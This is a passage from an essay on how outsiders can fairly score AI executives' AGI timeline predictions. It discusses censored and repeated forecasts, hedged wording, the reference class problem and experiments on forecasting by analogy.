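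If the reference class of earlier insiders contains only founders whose companies lasted, it will favor people whose technology arrived roughly when they needed it, and its delay ratios will be too low. Some of today's executives lead companies that may still fail, so a fair comparison should also include leaders of once prominent companies that later closed.

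## Counting predictions that are vague, repeated or still open

An outsider with a list of insiders' predictions still has to decide how to score them. Some have not come due, some repeat an earlier prediction with a later date, and some are too vague to tell what would count as a miss. The outsider's rules for these cases can make the same insiders look accurate or very inaccurate.

### The earliest dates come due first

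In an invented example, ten executives predict at the end of 2024 when a technology will arrive. Their predicted dates are one year apart, from the end of 2025 to the end of 2034. The technology arrives at the end of 2030, so the dates are only half a year too early on average.

Someone who audits the list at the end of 2026 finds that two of the predicted dates have passed and both were wrong. The other eight executives are not counted yet. The group's record improves as later audits include more of them, even though nobody has changed a prediction.

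| Audit at the end of | Expired dates | Expired dates that were too early | Average error of expired dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 years early |
| 2028 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 years early |
| 2030 | 6 | 5 | 2.5 years early |
| 2032 | 8 | 5 | 1.5 years early |
| 2034 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 years early |

The last column uses the true arrival date, which the first two auditors could not have known. The contrast is larger in delay ratios. The two dates that had expired by 2026 have ratios of 6 and 3, while the median for all ten is 1.1.

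Until a technology arrives, every predicted arrival date that has passed is a miss, and every prediction that it would not arrive by a date now past is correct. The first audits therefore could not have found anything else. The failure of every expired AGI date shows that the people who named the earliest dates were wrong, but it is not evidence about those who named 2028 or 2032.

jessicata, who reviews AI predictions on LessWrong every year, collected dozens made in 2025 but could at first score only the five that were about 2025 itself. Four expected AI to do something impressive or dangerous, and were wrong or probably wrong. The fifth came from Marcus, who said that no single system would solve more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of the year, and he was right. The review acknowledges a further selection effect, which is that people who make notable predictions about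 the near term are more likely to expect impressive AI soon.

Even careful studies report on short forecasts first. Tetlock asked political experts for forecasts covering one to 25 years. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, notes that when Tetlock published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due, so his "long-term" results mostly cover three to five years. But Tetlock set the periods himself, so a short period didn't reflect an expert's optimism, whereas executives pick their own dates and the optimists pick nearer ones.

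### When leaving out open predictions flatters insiders

The predictions still open in the 2026 audit were the cautious ones, whereas those still open in a collection of older promises about many technologies are often long overdue.

In a hypothetical set of eight promises, each about a different technology, five of the technologies have arrived, at delay ratios of 0.8, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. The other three have not, and their ratios have reached 1.2, 2.5 and 4 so far. The median of the five that arrived is 1.5, but two of the open cases are already well above that.

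Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They commonly use the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each open case for as long as anyone has observed it and then removes it. Applied to delay ratios, it has five steps:

1. List the ratios at which technologies arrived, from lowest to highest.
2. At each ratio, count the technologies that were still waiting just before it, leaving out open cases that have not got that far.
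3. Work out what fraction of them did not arrive at that ratio.
4. Multiply together all the fractions so far. The result is the estimated share of technologies that take longer than this ratio.
5. Take as the median the first ratio at which that share is half or less.

| Delay ratio | Technologies still waiting | Fraction that did not arrive | Estimated share taking longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 7/8 | 87.5% |
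| 1 | 7 | 6/7 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 5 | 4/5 | 60% |
| 2 | 4 | 3/4 | 45% |
| 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 22.5% |

The number waiting falls from seven to five between ratios of 1 and 1.5 because one technology arrived at 1 and another is still open at 1.2. The median ratio is 2, so an outsider would adjust a three-year promise to six years. Dropping the open cases would reduce that to four and a half years. Treating them as if they had arrived today gives a median of 1.75, which is also too low.

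The method assumes that an open case has the same prospects as the other technologies that had not arrived by the same ratio. This assumption fails when some technologies never arrive and the collector marks them as open at the point where their builders gave up, because the calculation then treats them as if they might still arrive. A collector who knows that a technology will never arrive should keep counting it as not yet arrived at every later ratio. If all three open technologies in the example never arrive, the median rises to 2.5 and the average delay is infinite. If more than half of all technologies never arrive, there is no finite median either.

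Mixing short and long promises also violates the assumption. Three years after an insider makes a one-year promise and a ten-year promise, the first has reached a ratio of 3 and the second only 0.3. The cases that leave the count at low ratios are therefore mostly long promises. Since short promises tend to have higher ratios, the remaining cases will make the median too high. An outsider can reduce this error by calculating separate medians for short and long promises.

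The method can't produce a median from AGI predictions alone. If AGI has not arrived, the estimated share of predictions still unfulfilled stays at 100 percent, however many executives have made them. The outsider has to use predictions about other technologies.

### Repeated predictions

Journalists ask the same few executives about AGI again and again, so one person can take up many lines in a list. If someone makes a prediction every year for ten years and any two of the statements have a correlation of 0.8, the earlier formula for related forecasts gives

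10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2

Assuming a correlation of 0.8 between them, the ten statements carry about as much weight as 1.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of statements would count for only 1.25. If the correlation were 0.5, ten statements would count for 1.8.

Counting by statement instead of by person can reverse a result. Suppose nine insiders each make one prediction that comes true on time, while a tenth makes ten predictions, all with a delay ratio of 3. The median ratio is 3 across the 19 statements and 1 across the ten people.

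It can be hard to tell a repeated prediction from a new one, as with Musk's. In April 2024 he guessed the end of 2025. In 2025, according to jessicata, he said that AI smarter than any human at anything might come that year, and otherwise "next year for sure". In August 2026 he gave a date of the end of 2027. One could record these as a single prediction that has slipped by two years, or as three predictions of different milestones. As of early December 2026, the first date has passed, the second is a few weeks away, and the third is a year away.

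A forecaster can also push a date back before it arrives. In the April 2024 statement that Marcus quotes, Musk also guessed that AI's total computing capacity would exceed that of all humans in five years. According to *Elon Musk* (2026), a report in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, he said in July 2026 that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humanity in roughly five years. The date has moved from about 2029 to about 2031, but a scorer who checks only expired dates would miss this.

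Keeping one statement per person prevents people who repeat their predictions from getting extra weight, but the collector must then decide which statement to keep. The latest statement before a technology arrives will usually have the smallest error in years, because it was made closest to the arrival. The first leaves out anything the speaker learned later. The collector needs to choose a rule before looking at how the predicted dates turned out.

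### One sentence, several predictions

Hedged statements are harder to score than firm ones, and people often drop the hedge when they repeat them. In October 2024, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay about what he calls powerful AI. He defined it as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work by itself on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, a definition that *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) repeats. He wrote in the 2024 essay that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but that there were also ways it could take much longer (quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering).

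This gives an earliest plausible year but no deadline, so the prediction would survive even if powerful AI arrived in 2045. Others have read it differently:

- The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* concluded that Amodei had no clear timeline.
- Lockwood, on his website, writes that Amodei "expects superintelligence" as early as 2026.
- Anthropic cited the essay in recommendations to the US government in March 2025, saying "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027.
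- Amodei himself recalled in February 2026 that he had said "2026, maybe 2027", and called it a hunch.

Anthropic's version is a real prediction, and a collector should record it under March 2025 but not use it to turn the 2024 essay into a firm forecast. Amodei's recollection, from the podcaster Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, is good evidence of what Amodei believed in 2026 but weaker evidence of what he told readers in 2024.

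News reports can also make a prediction sound firmer than it was. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reported Amodei as saying that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. In the World Economic Forum's transcript of a discussion at the same meeting, Amodei said that AI "might be" six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do. He may have been firmer elsewhere at Davos. The transcript carries a warning that speech recognition software produced it, so a careful coder would check the recording.

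Reports sometimes weaken a prediction. Musk posted in August 2026 that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level, but Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) summarized this as matching or exceeding people in nearly all digital work, which is an easier test.

Relative dates are another source of error. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", and presented this as what he had said in his 2024 essay. The earliest date is 2027 if counted from the new essay, but 2025 or 2026 if counted from the old one. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for "a year or two longer". The scaling laws are observed patterns in how AI improves as developers use more computing power. If they break down within that period, the forecast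 will not have failed, because its condition will not have been met.

### Forecasts with probabilities

A forecast of "50 percent by 2030" is clearer than one of "as early as 2030", but one outcome can't show that it was wrong. A scorer would normally collect many 50 percent forecasts and check whether about half came true. This doesn't work for AGI, because if ten executives use the same definition and each give a 50 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2030, either all ten forecasts will come true or none will.

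Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make Anthropic's prediction testable. The post, from November 2025, reads "we expect" as a probability above 50 percent, and words like "could" in other statements from the company as perhaps above 25 percent. It settles on about 50 percent. It then infers three things that powerful AI should be able to do:

- fully or almost fully automate AI research and development;
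- do the same for the remote scientific work of a typical company or laboratory in most relevant fields;
- automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

Redwood Research would call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously could do none of these by the start of July 2027. That deadline is a few months after the stated date, and one of the three abilities might be enough to avoid a clear miss. According to the post, outsiders may have to wait longer for a verdict if a company does not release its strongest systems.

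The post estimated about a 6 percent chance of powerful AI by early 2027. Suppose an outsider starts out thinking that Anthropic's 50 percent forecast and the post's 6 percent forecast are equally likely to be right. If powerful AI does not arrive by then, the outsider should put 65 percent on the post's forecast, since 0.94 / (0.94 + 0.5) ≈ 0.65. If it does arrive, the outsider should put 89 percent on Anthropic's. A miss would therefore be fairly weak evidence against Anthropic, while a hit would be strong evidence in its favor. Redwood Research makes a similar point about a miss, but says that people who made the prediction should still admit that it failed.

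Speakers often give more than one probability. Patel asked Amodei when AI would be as useful to him as a human video editor with six months' experience. Amodei had a roughly 50/50 hunch that it would happen within one to three years, and put at least 90 percent on it happening within ten. Someone who recorded only one of these figures could date the prediction to either 2029 or 2036.

At Davos in January 2026, the moderator reminded Hassabis that he had given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of the decade, and he said he was "still on the same kind of timeline". The probability in the World Economic Forum transcript is therefore in the moderator's words, and "the end of the decade" could mean 2029 or 2030. Kahn reported the same probability but also quoted Hassabis as saying "five to 10 years", a range whose midpoint is the middle of 2033. If AGI arrived at the end of 2030,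 his delay ratio would be about 1 based on the probability and about 0.7 based on the range.

### Do Amodei's two timelines conflict?

In a 2023 interview, Patel asked Amodei when AI would reach roughly human level. Amodei replied that it depended on the threshold. He thought AI that seemed like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation could be two or three years away. In February 2025, he wrote that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would exist possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030.

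Commenters on the EA Forum disagreed about whether these were two dates for the same thing. Fenwick argued that talking like an educated person and doing new scientific research are different abilities, so Amodei could reasonably have different timelines for them. Another commenter thought a well-educated human and a highly intelligent one were roughly the same, and had never seen Amodei explain the difference.

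The score depends on whether the two milestones are the same. If they are, Amodei's date slipped by about a year in the 18 months between the statements. If they are different, he made one prediction whose date has passed and another that is still open. Patel told Amodei in February 2026 that the 2023 prediction had been right, but Patel found this unsatisfying because he had expected such a system to be able to automate large parts of white-collar work.

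Fenwick has the better argument, since the specific test Amodei named in 2023 was only about conversation. But Patel's disappointment shows that a prediction can come true as worded without the consequences that listeners took it to imply, and they may have cared mainly about those consequences.

A similar dispute concerns Amodei's prediction in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. jessicata marked the prediction "false in the relevant sense", rejecting the number of lines as a measure. Redwood Research also thought it had not come true, but called the situation somewhat complicated. Amodei told Patel that it had come true at Anthropic and among many users of its models, and that people had mistaken a weak claim about lines of code for a claim about engineers' jobs.

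The prediction is hard to score because it did not specify whose code it was about. Anthropic may not be the most favorable case. A commenter on jessicata's review expected AI to write a larger share of the code at companies doing routine work, though Anthropic has its own reasons to use its product. Amodei told Patel that he had made the prediction eight or nine months earlier. Counting from then would move the final deadline from September 2025 to November or December.

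### Changing definitions of AGI

Executives' predicted dates for AGI are hard to compare because each executive defines AGI differently. According to Kahn, Hassabis told an audience at Davos that AGI must have all the cognitive abilities of humans, "and I mean all", including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. The working definition used by an expert group at the World Economic Forum requires only human-like performance on cognitive tasks across a range of digital settings. A system could meet the forum's definition years before it met Hassabis's.

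jessicata quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as saying in 2025 that AGI would "probably" be developed during the current president's term, which ends in January 2029. But in January 2026, Kahn reported Altman as saying that we were already beginning to slip past human-level AGI toward superintelligence. Given that description, Altman's prediction may already have come true by his own standard, though it could still fail by Hassabis's.

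Kahn's paraphrase is also hard to reconcile with a later remark. In a September 2026 interview cited by Marcus, Altman said that a year earlier he had not thought we were on a short-term path to superintelligence. He may have changed his mind or used "superintelligence" differently. A coder would need the full wording of both statements, and Altman's definitions at the time, before treating one as a revision of the other.

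The table shows what a coder could record from some of these statements.

| Statement | What it commits the speaker to | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023: an educated person in conversation, in two or three years | A possible date with a narrow test | Due in 2026 |
| Musk, April 2024: smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025 | A best guess | Expired |
| Amodei, October 2024: "as early as 2026" | An earliest plausible year | No deadline |
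| Anthropic, March 2025: "we expect" late 2026 or early 2027 | More likely than not by early 2027 | Running |
| Musk, 2025: "next year for sure" | A firm deadline | Running until the end of the month |
| Altman, 2025: "probably" in this president's term | More likely than not by January 2029 | Running, unless AGI has a loose definition |
| Hassabis, January 2026: 50 percent by the end of the decade | A median of 2029 or 2030 | Running |
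| Musk, August 2026: superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027 | A firm deadline | Running |

Of the deadlines for broadly superhuman or human-level AI, only Musk's has expired. A 100 percent failure rate for these AGI dates would be based on a single sentence from him.

### How current scorecards choose and grade their entries

Published scorecards tend to favor predictions that are bold, specific and quick to check. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) graded "the boldest AI predictions" from November and December 2025 in April 2026, when only very short-term forecasts could have come due. jessicata describes the LessWrong collection as a convenience sample and prefers specific, near-term predictions because they can be evaluated sooner. Both choices are reasonable for a yearly review, but they include more promises with short deadlines, which have high delay ratios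 when they are late.

Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) notes predictions that are too vague to evaluate but does not score them. This avoids arbitrary verdicts, but it means that only executives who make specific predictions, such as by naming a year, can be marked wrong. Those who hedge every statement get no score, so the results do not describe them.

The AI Prophecy Index tracks 56 predictions by three chosen forecasters, Aschenbrenner, Cotra and the researcher Carl Shulman, and calculates their hit rate only from predictions that have resolved. A prediction that something will happen by 2028 can come true in 2026 but can't fail until 2028, so hits enter the count before misses. Suppose ten predictions about separate events all have a deadline at the end of 2030. Five come true, one in each year from 2026 to 2030, and the other five fail. At the end of 2027 the hit rate is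 100 percent, with two hits and no misses, but the final rate is 50 percent.

In 2026, the index already listed as confirmed Aschenbrenner's prediction that AI investment would reach $1 trillion a year by about 2027. The opposite happens with AGI dates, where all the predictions are about the same event and the misses are counted before any hits.

The index's partly automated grading is also generous in places. It confirmed Aschenbrenner's prediction of $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026 by adding up the revenue of three whole cloud businesses. The March evaluation discussed earlier counted only AI revenue and called the same prediction his clearest miss. Another listed prediction, which the index judges to hold, is that no major AI laboratory has committed a set amount of computing power to alignment research at a critical stage. This describes the present, so it can be true without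 showing any skill at forecasting.

A scorer can reduce this freedom by writing down the standards early. *Situational Awareness* (2026), the two-year scorecard of Aschenbrenner's essay of the same name, states what evidence would change each verdict. It set these conditions after two years of results, so they limit the scorer's freedom more in later verdicts than in the first ones.

The annual State of AI Report avoids most of the timing problems. Each edition makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them all. Because every prediction in an edition has the same deadline, neither early hits nor early misses can dominate. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The success rate still depends on how the partly right predictions are counted. It is 48 percent if they count as misses, 67 percent if they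 count as hits, and 57 percent with the half credit the report gives them.

These are one-year forecasts by people who choose their own questions, so their success rate doesn't apply to executives' predicted dates for AGI. The forecasts do show that a publisher can keep a complete record for years if it fixes its list of forecasts in advance.

### Why old long-range forecasts are hard to score

An outsider could avoid open predictions by using forecasts from decades ago, whose deadlines have passed. Muehlhauser tried this with forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. He found a few systematic evaluations, all with serious limitations, and commissioned a follow-up to one of the most transparent. He concluded that it was hard to learn much from any of them, and gave seven reasons.

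Many forecasts are too imprecise to judge. In 1964, one forecast was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser notes that this could be true of different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means access for thousands, millions or billions of people. An outsider calculating a delay ratio would have to choose one of these meanings, knowing how each would affect the result.

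Even a precise forecast can be impossible to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of people aged 14 or older in the United States at about 232 million by 2000. Two sources for the actual figure disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 or older. A technology's arrival date can be at least as uncertain, since few people record when something first became good enough.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. If half of a person's forecasts come true, that person was well calibrated if they gave each a 50 percent chance, but overconfident if they gave each 90 percent.

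There is also usually no baseline showing how hard the questions were. Tetlock could compare his experts with random guessing because his questions, such as whether a leader would still be in office on a certain date, had fixed sets of answers. Questions about when a new technology will arrive have no such set. Muehlhauser suggests comparing forecasts with a simple trend or a poll of educated people from the same time, but these are seldom available. The State of AI Report's success rate is hard to interpret because we don't know how many of its predictions an ordinary reader would have got right.

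The forecasters may not have been trying very hard to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent studies had ever gone back to check the forecasts. Few studies were designed to show which methods or traits made forecasts more accurate, so readers can't use them to separate the effect of being an insider from the effects of other factors.

Muehlhauser's last reason is that old forecasts may not resemble the ones people want to judge now. He was thinking of his employer's forecasts about its grants, which concern different questions and come from staff with different training. The same doubt applies to AI executives' forecasts, because most of the old forecasts he examined came from organized forecasting exercises, whose participants were not necessarily raising money for the technologies they were asked about.

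## How analogies are chosen

After deciding how to score predictions, an outsider still has to choose which technologies to take them from. People who compare AGI with self-driving cars and fusion have already made this choice.

In an invented example, an insider promises a new technology in four years. An outsider remembers two earlier technologies that took 2.5 and 3 times as long as promised. The median is 2.75, so the outsider adjusts the forecast to 11 years. A colleague then mentions three others that took 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 times as long as promised. The median of all five is 1.1, which lowers the forecast to 4.4 years.

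| Technologies counted | Median delay ratio | A four-year promise becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The two latest | 2.75 | 11 years |
| All five | 1.1 | 4.4 years |
| The two most punctual | 0.95 | 3.8 years |
| All five and a sixth with a ratio of 2 | 1.55 | 6.2 years |

Every row uses accurate records and correct arithmetic. The median of all five is also unreliable, since adding one more late technology raises it by about 40 percent. It also doesn't show that two of the five took at least two and a half times as long as promised.

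Self-driving cars and fusion come to mind partly because they are late. The builders of an overdue technology keep making new promises, while few people care about old predictions for a technology that arrived on schedule. Someone can therefore list mostly overdue technologies without meaning to make insiders look bad.

There are also many classes to choose from. Ten candidate technologies can form 968 different classes of three or more.

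### The reference class problem

One case belongs to many classes, an outcome is more frequent in some of them than in others, and nothing in the data identifies the right class. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn wrote about it in the 1860s, and Hans Reichenbach later took it up. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it arises for every major account of probability, including those that do not define probability as a frequency.

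Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, adapt a definition from Hájek. The problem arises for a case that belongs to two classes, S₁ and S₂, if neither class contains the other and

Pr(F | S₁) ≠ Pr(F | S₂)

Here F is the outcome of interest, such as arriving on time, and Pr(F | S₁) is the share of cases in S₁ that have it.

Their main example is a rodeo with 1,000 people in the audience, only 10 of whom paid. The audience includes ten Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he failed to pay is 99 percent if we treat him as a member of the audience, 10 percent as a Scout, and 33 percent as a Canadian.

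The totals in this example happen to answer the question. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so one of them must be both a Scout and a Canadian, and only Alfred is both. Reichenbach advised gathering more information about the overlap between the classes, which works here. His advice helps less with AGI, which one could class with software products, with very expensive engineering projects, or with goals that scientists have pursued for decades, because few past technologies belong to all three classes.

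If a reference class is narrowed far enough, it contains only the case being predicted. *Multitudinous outside views*, a 2020 post by a superforecaster, discusses how likely Kim Jong Un is to stay alive. The class could be North Korean men of his age, his relatives, or dictators of small countries. But he is the only dictator who has nuclear weapons and knows that Muammar Qaddafi gave up his weapons program and died in a revolt. The post argues that people choose classes according to their model of the world, so a demographer and a political scientist will choose differently. An outsider who uses a reference class to avoid relying on a theory therefore still relies on one to choose the class.

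Roth and Tolbert argue that the reference class problem shrinks when people make many predictions. Suppose a hospital has two statistical models that predict which patients will return within 12 weeks. The models seem equally good but disagree about many patients. The hospital can look at what happened to those patients, show that at least one model was wrong about them, and correct it. Nobody can do this for a single prediction, and AGI will arrive at most once. However, an outsider could test several rules for choosing reference classes on many earlier technologies and apply the best rule to AGI.

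Theising, Wied and Ziggel (*Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, 2021) tested rules of this kind on 21,808 American companies between 1950 and 2019. For each company, they formed a class of earlier cases that resembled it in one respect, and used that class's later sales growth as the forecast. They then checked where the company's actual growth fell within its class. If a rule picks good classes, about a tenth of companies should end up in the bottom tenth of their class, another tenth in the next, and so on. Classes based on past operating margins did particularly well.

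A similar study of company earnings, *Forecasting earnings using k nearest neighbors*, found that forecasts were most accurate with 90 matches for each company. The researchers chose that number using only data from 1979 to 1995, to avoid fitting it too closely to the whole record.

Even databases this large overrepresent survivors. In the sales study, the survival rate was 97 percent over one year but 48 percent over ten, so the ten-year classes show growth only for companies that lasted. No comparable database of the dates that insiders predicted for technologies seems to exist, and nobody has tested which kinds of similarity predict a delay.

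### Reference class tennis

People who disagree about AGI can each propose the reference class that suits them, which Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis." He was responding to a claim that people should dismiss predictions of an AI-driven upheaval because they belong with prophecies of a new world, which had supposedly always failed. The economist Robin Hanson had instead compared such an upheaval to earlier jumps in economic growth, such as the one that farming brought, and inferred that the economy might next double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would pick the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which would make a forecast of little change look far too conservative. Whatever happened, one of the three could say afterward that it resembled their examples.

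People arguing about insiders' predicted dates also tend to choose analogies that favor their side. A skeptic cites fusion. An enthusiast responds with the Moon landing, which President Kennedy proposed in May 1961 to achieve before the end of the decade. NASA succeeded in July 1969, for a delay ratio of about 0.95. The skeptic objects that NASA had an enormous budget, and the enthusiast replies that AI companies do too. Each objection may be reasonable, but people rarely raise one against a case that supports their own view.

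Taking more cases from history may not help, because famous cases are selected too. Yudkowsky noted that they may be unusual breaks with the past that nobody could have foreseen, which would make forecasting from precedent look worse than it is. Someone who prefers detailed reasoning can also pick out the one person who happened to foresee such a break. Looking only at historical disputes also leaves out questions whose answers were too obvious to argue about. Yudkowsky wanted both sides to say what they expected to find before anyone looked.

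Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* (2008) shows how such an argument gets stuck. A fictional Plato reasons that waking comes from sleep, so life must come from death. His opponent asks why life is not more like a candle, which burns out and does not light again. Each comparison seems natural to the person making it, and neither can prove the other wrong. The opponent suggests arguing about how the process works internally, because that at least produces claims people can test. Plato answers that they might then agree on something foolish.

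This suggestion is useful to people who understand the technology, but less so to an outsider who turned to track records because they could not judge the technical arguments.

### The dispute over the term "outside view"

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) argues that people should stop using the term "outside view." The term originally meant reference class forecasting, but Kokotajlo had heard people apply it to extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, and dismissing ideas because they sound weird. He guessed that only about 20 percent of uses involved reference classes. As a result, he thought, people were trusting all these methods because of evidence that supports only reference class forecasting.

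One of Kokotajlo's examples is a correction for selection bias. Someone notices that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join a community concerned with AI, so they move their own predicted date for AGI later to compensate. This may be sensible, but they chose the size of the adjustment by intuition and may have ignored biases in the other direction. Kokotajlo does not count this as reference class forecasting.

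He also distinguishes reference classes from analogies, which can rely on fewer cases and weaker similarities. By that standard, an argument that mentions only cars and fusion is an analogy. Yudkowsky responded to the post with a stricter test, under which a comparison is an analogy only if the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other. Another commenter thought the distinction was a matter of degree, since even predicting next year from the last ten requires judging that the years are alike.

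Dan Lovallo coined the term "outside view" with Kahneman. In the McKinsey podcast *How to take the 'outside view'*, he regrets that people confuse it with the view of an outside party, when he and Kahneman meant statistical data.

A reviewer criticized the permanent ban in Kokotajlo's post as too absolute. The reviewer argued that people also misuse words such as "truth", and that it is better to ask speakers what they mean. Kokotajlo found this milder advice sensible but stood by his own.

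Another reply is more relevant to the reference class problem. In forecasting tournaments, people compete to predict events such as coups and elections. Every question has many possible reference classes, and forecasters must use judgment to choose between them, yet the best forecasters do well. Their success suggests that the choice is not hopeless. Kokotajlo agreed with this point, though the commenter who raised it accepted that the problem might be far worse for other subjects.

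AGI dates are probably one of those subjects. Tournament forecasters answer many questions and learn fairly soon whether they were right, so they can find out which comparisons work. Some of their success also comes from avoiding the choice of a comparison. In *Multitudinous outside views*, the author recalls using the probabilities implied by option prices to answer stock-price questions, and scoring far better than superforecasters who built models from past prices.

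### Experiments on choosing analogies

A few experiments have compared ways of choosing similar cases. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) reports two tests. In the first, on private-equity decisions, forming a reference class worked better than using a few analogies familiar to the decision maker.

McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes what appears to be the same exercise. A group at a private-equity company forecast the return on one of its current investments by working through the steps needed to meet its targets, and the median forecast was about 50 percent. The group then compared the investment with categories of similar ones, looking at relative quality and average returns, and found that its forecast was more than double the return on the most similar. According to Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns*, investors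 who learned of such a gap promptly lowered their forecasts. But the investment in McKinsey Quarterly's account was still running, so this exercise alone does not show that the lower forecast was correct.

In the second test, the researchers predicted film revenues. Lovallo explains in the podcast that they compared each film with 40 others chosen by genre, actors and story line. Participants saw only a poster and a short description and rated how similar the films were. When the researchers added these ratings to the usual statistical predictors, such as the budget, the average error was 25 percent.

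Lovallo contrasts this with the head of a film studio, who told him that the studio's average error was 100 percent. The studio usually based its forecasts on one earlier film and had never used more than two. The comparison is loose, because the studio head's examples were films that should have made $100 million but made $50 million or $150 million, which are errors of only 50 percent of the forecast. Lovallo and colleagues' finding that the new method beat regression models is better evidence.

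Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, studied eight conflicts in which participants had to predict what the parties would decide. Their procedure had four steps:

1. An expert lists as many similar past conflicts as possible.
2. The expert rates how similar each one is to the present conflict.
3. The expert matches the outcome of each past conflict to one of the possible outcomes of the present one.
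4. An administrator derives the forecast from these answers.

Experts using unaided judgment were right 32 percent of the time, only slightly better than chance. With structured analogies, they were right 46 percent of the time, and 60 percent when they could think of at least two analogies on their own and had direct experience of the closest one. Working together did not improve accuracy. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004), which compared 106 expert forecasts with 169 by novices, also reported poor results for unaided experts.

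Experts who can think of several similar conflicts and took part in one of them probably already know more and might have forecast better by any method, so the 60 percent figure does not show that everyone would do better by listing more analogies. The gain from 32 to 46 percent is better evidence for the procedure, though more than half the forecasts were still wrong.

Theising and colleagues criticize both papers because in each, people chose the similar cases subjectively and may have picked the ones that came to mind most easily. The criticism applies fully to the conflict experts, who drew up their own lists. It applies less to the film study, at least as Lovallo describes it, because fixed features determined which films were in the class.

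The experiments suggest that one or two familiar comparisons are a poor basis for forecasting technology dates. Someone who cites only cars and fusion is forecasting much as the studio head did. Compiling more cases doesn't have to take long. McKinsey Quarterly reports that in 2004 Kalev Sepp, a former US special-forces officer, put together a class of 53 counterinsurgencies in little more than 36 hours to inform American strategy in Iraq.

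The accuracy figures for film forecasts don't apply to technology forecasts. Every film in a revenue database reached an audience and has recorded takings, whereas some technologies never arrive and others have disputed arrival dates. Film researchers can also use hundreds of past releases to check whether genre or budget matters.

Similarity ratings can also reintroduce the freedom that a larger class is supposed to remove. One simple way to use them is to count each case in proportion to its rating. Suppose a skeptic looks at the five technologies in the opening example and gives the two late ones 8 out of 10 for similarity and the other three 2 out of 10. The weighted average delay ratio is

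(8 × 2.5 + 8 × 3 + 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 1.0 + 2 × 1.1) / (8 + 8 + 2 + 2 + 2) ≈ 2.3

A four-year promise then becomes about nine years. An enthusiast who reverses the ratings gets a ratio of 1.25, or five years. The two forecasts are still far apart, though closer than if each forecaster had counted only their two favorite cases. The people who rated films were paid with a movie ticket and had no reason to favor a high or a low forecast.

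### When similarity justifies leaving a case out

Some cases do not belong in a given reference class. Yudkowsky points out in a dialogue that nobody should predict when a textbook will be finished from how late its author does the Christmas shopping. But in the same dialogue, Plato worries that if people may argue about classes, a software manager will say that his project belongs with projects that were delivered on time. That class is useless because its definition includes the outcome he wants to predict.

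Hindsight can have the same effect less obviously. In the 1970s, the music company EMI developed the CT scanner, a medical X-ray device, and eventually lost money on it. Lovallo suggests that EMI could have looked at earlier medical devices and at companies new to their field, and would have found its chances were low. He proposed this sensible-sounding class knowing that EMI had failed. If EMI had succeeded, someone could have explained the success with a class of companies that owned a technology nobody else had.

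A reason for excluding one case should exclude every other case it fits. If fusion does not count because it requires huge physical machines, the Moon landing does not count either. A skeptic who leaves out the Moon landing because a government paid for it should also leave out government-funded fusion programs. An outsider can check for cherry-picking by applying each stated reason to the whole list and seeing whether it removes only late cases or only punctual ones. A lopsided result does not prove bad faith, since the feature may affect delays, but whoever excluded the cases then needs evidence that it does.

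The most noticeable feature of a case may be the wrong one to base an analogy on. Roth and Tolbert retell an incident at a Washington club where most of the attendants were Black. A white woman handed her coat check to the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member, and told him to fetch her coat. All the attendants wore uniforms, so his clothes would have been a better guide than his race. Similarly, AGI may look more like a chatbot than like a fusion reactor, but that resemblance matters when forecasting its date only if technologies that look alike tend to have similar delay ratios.

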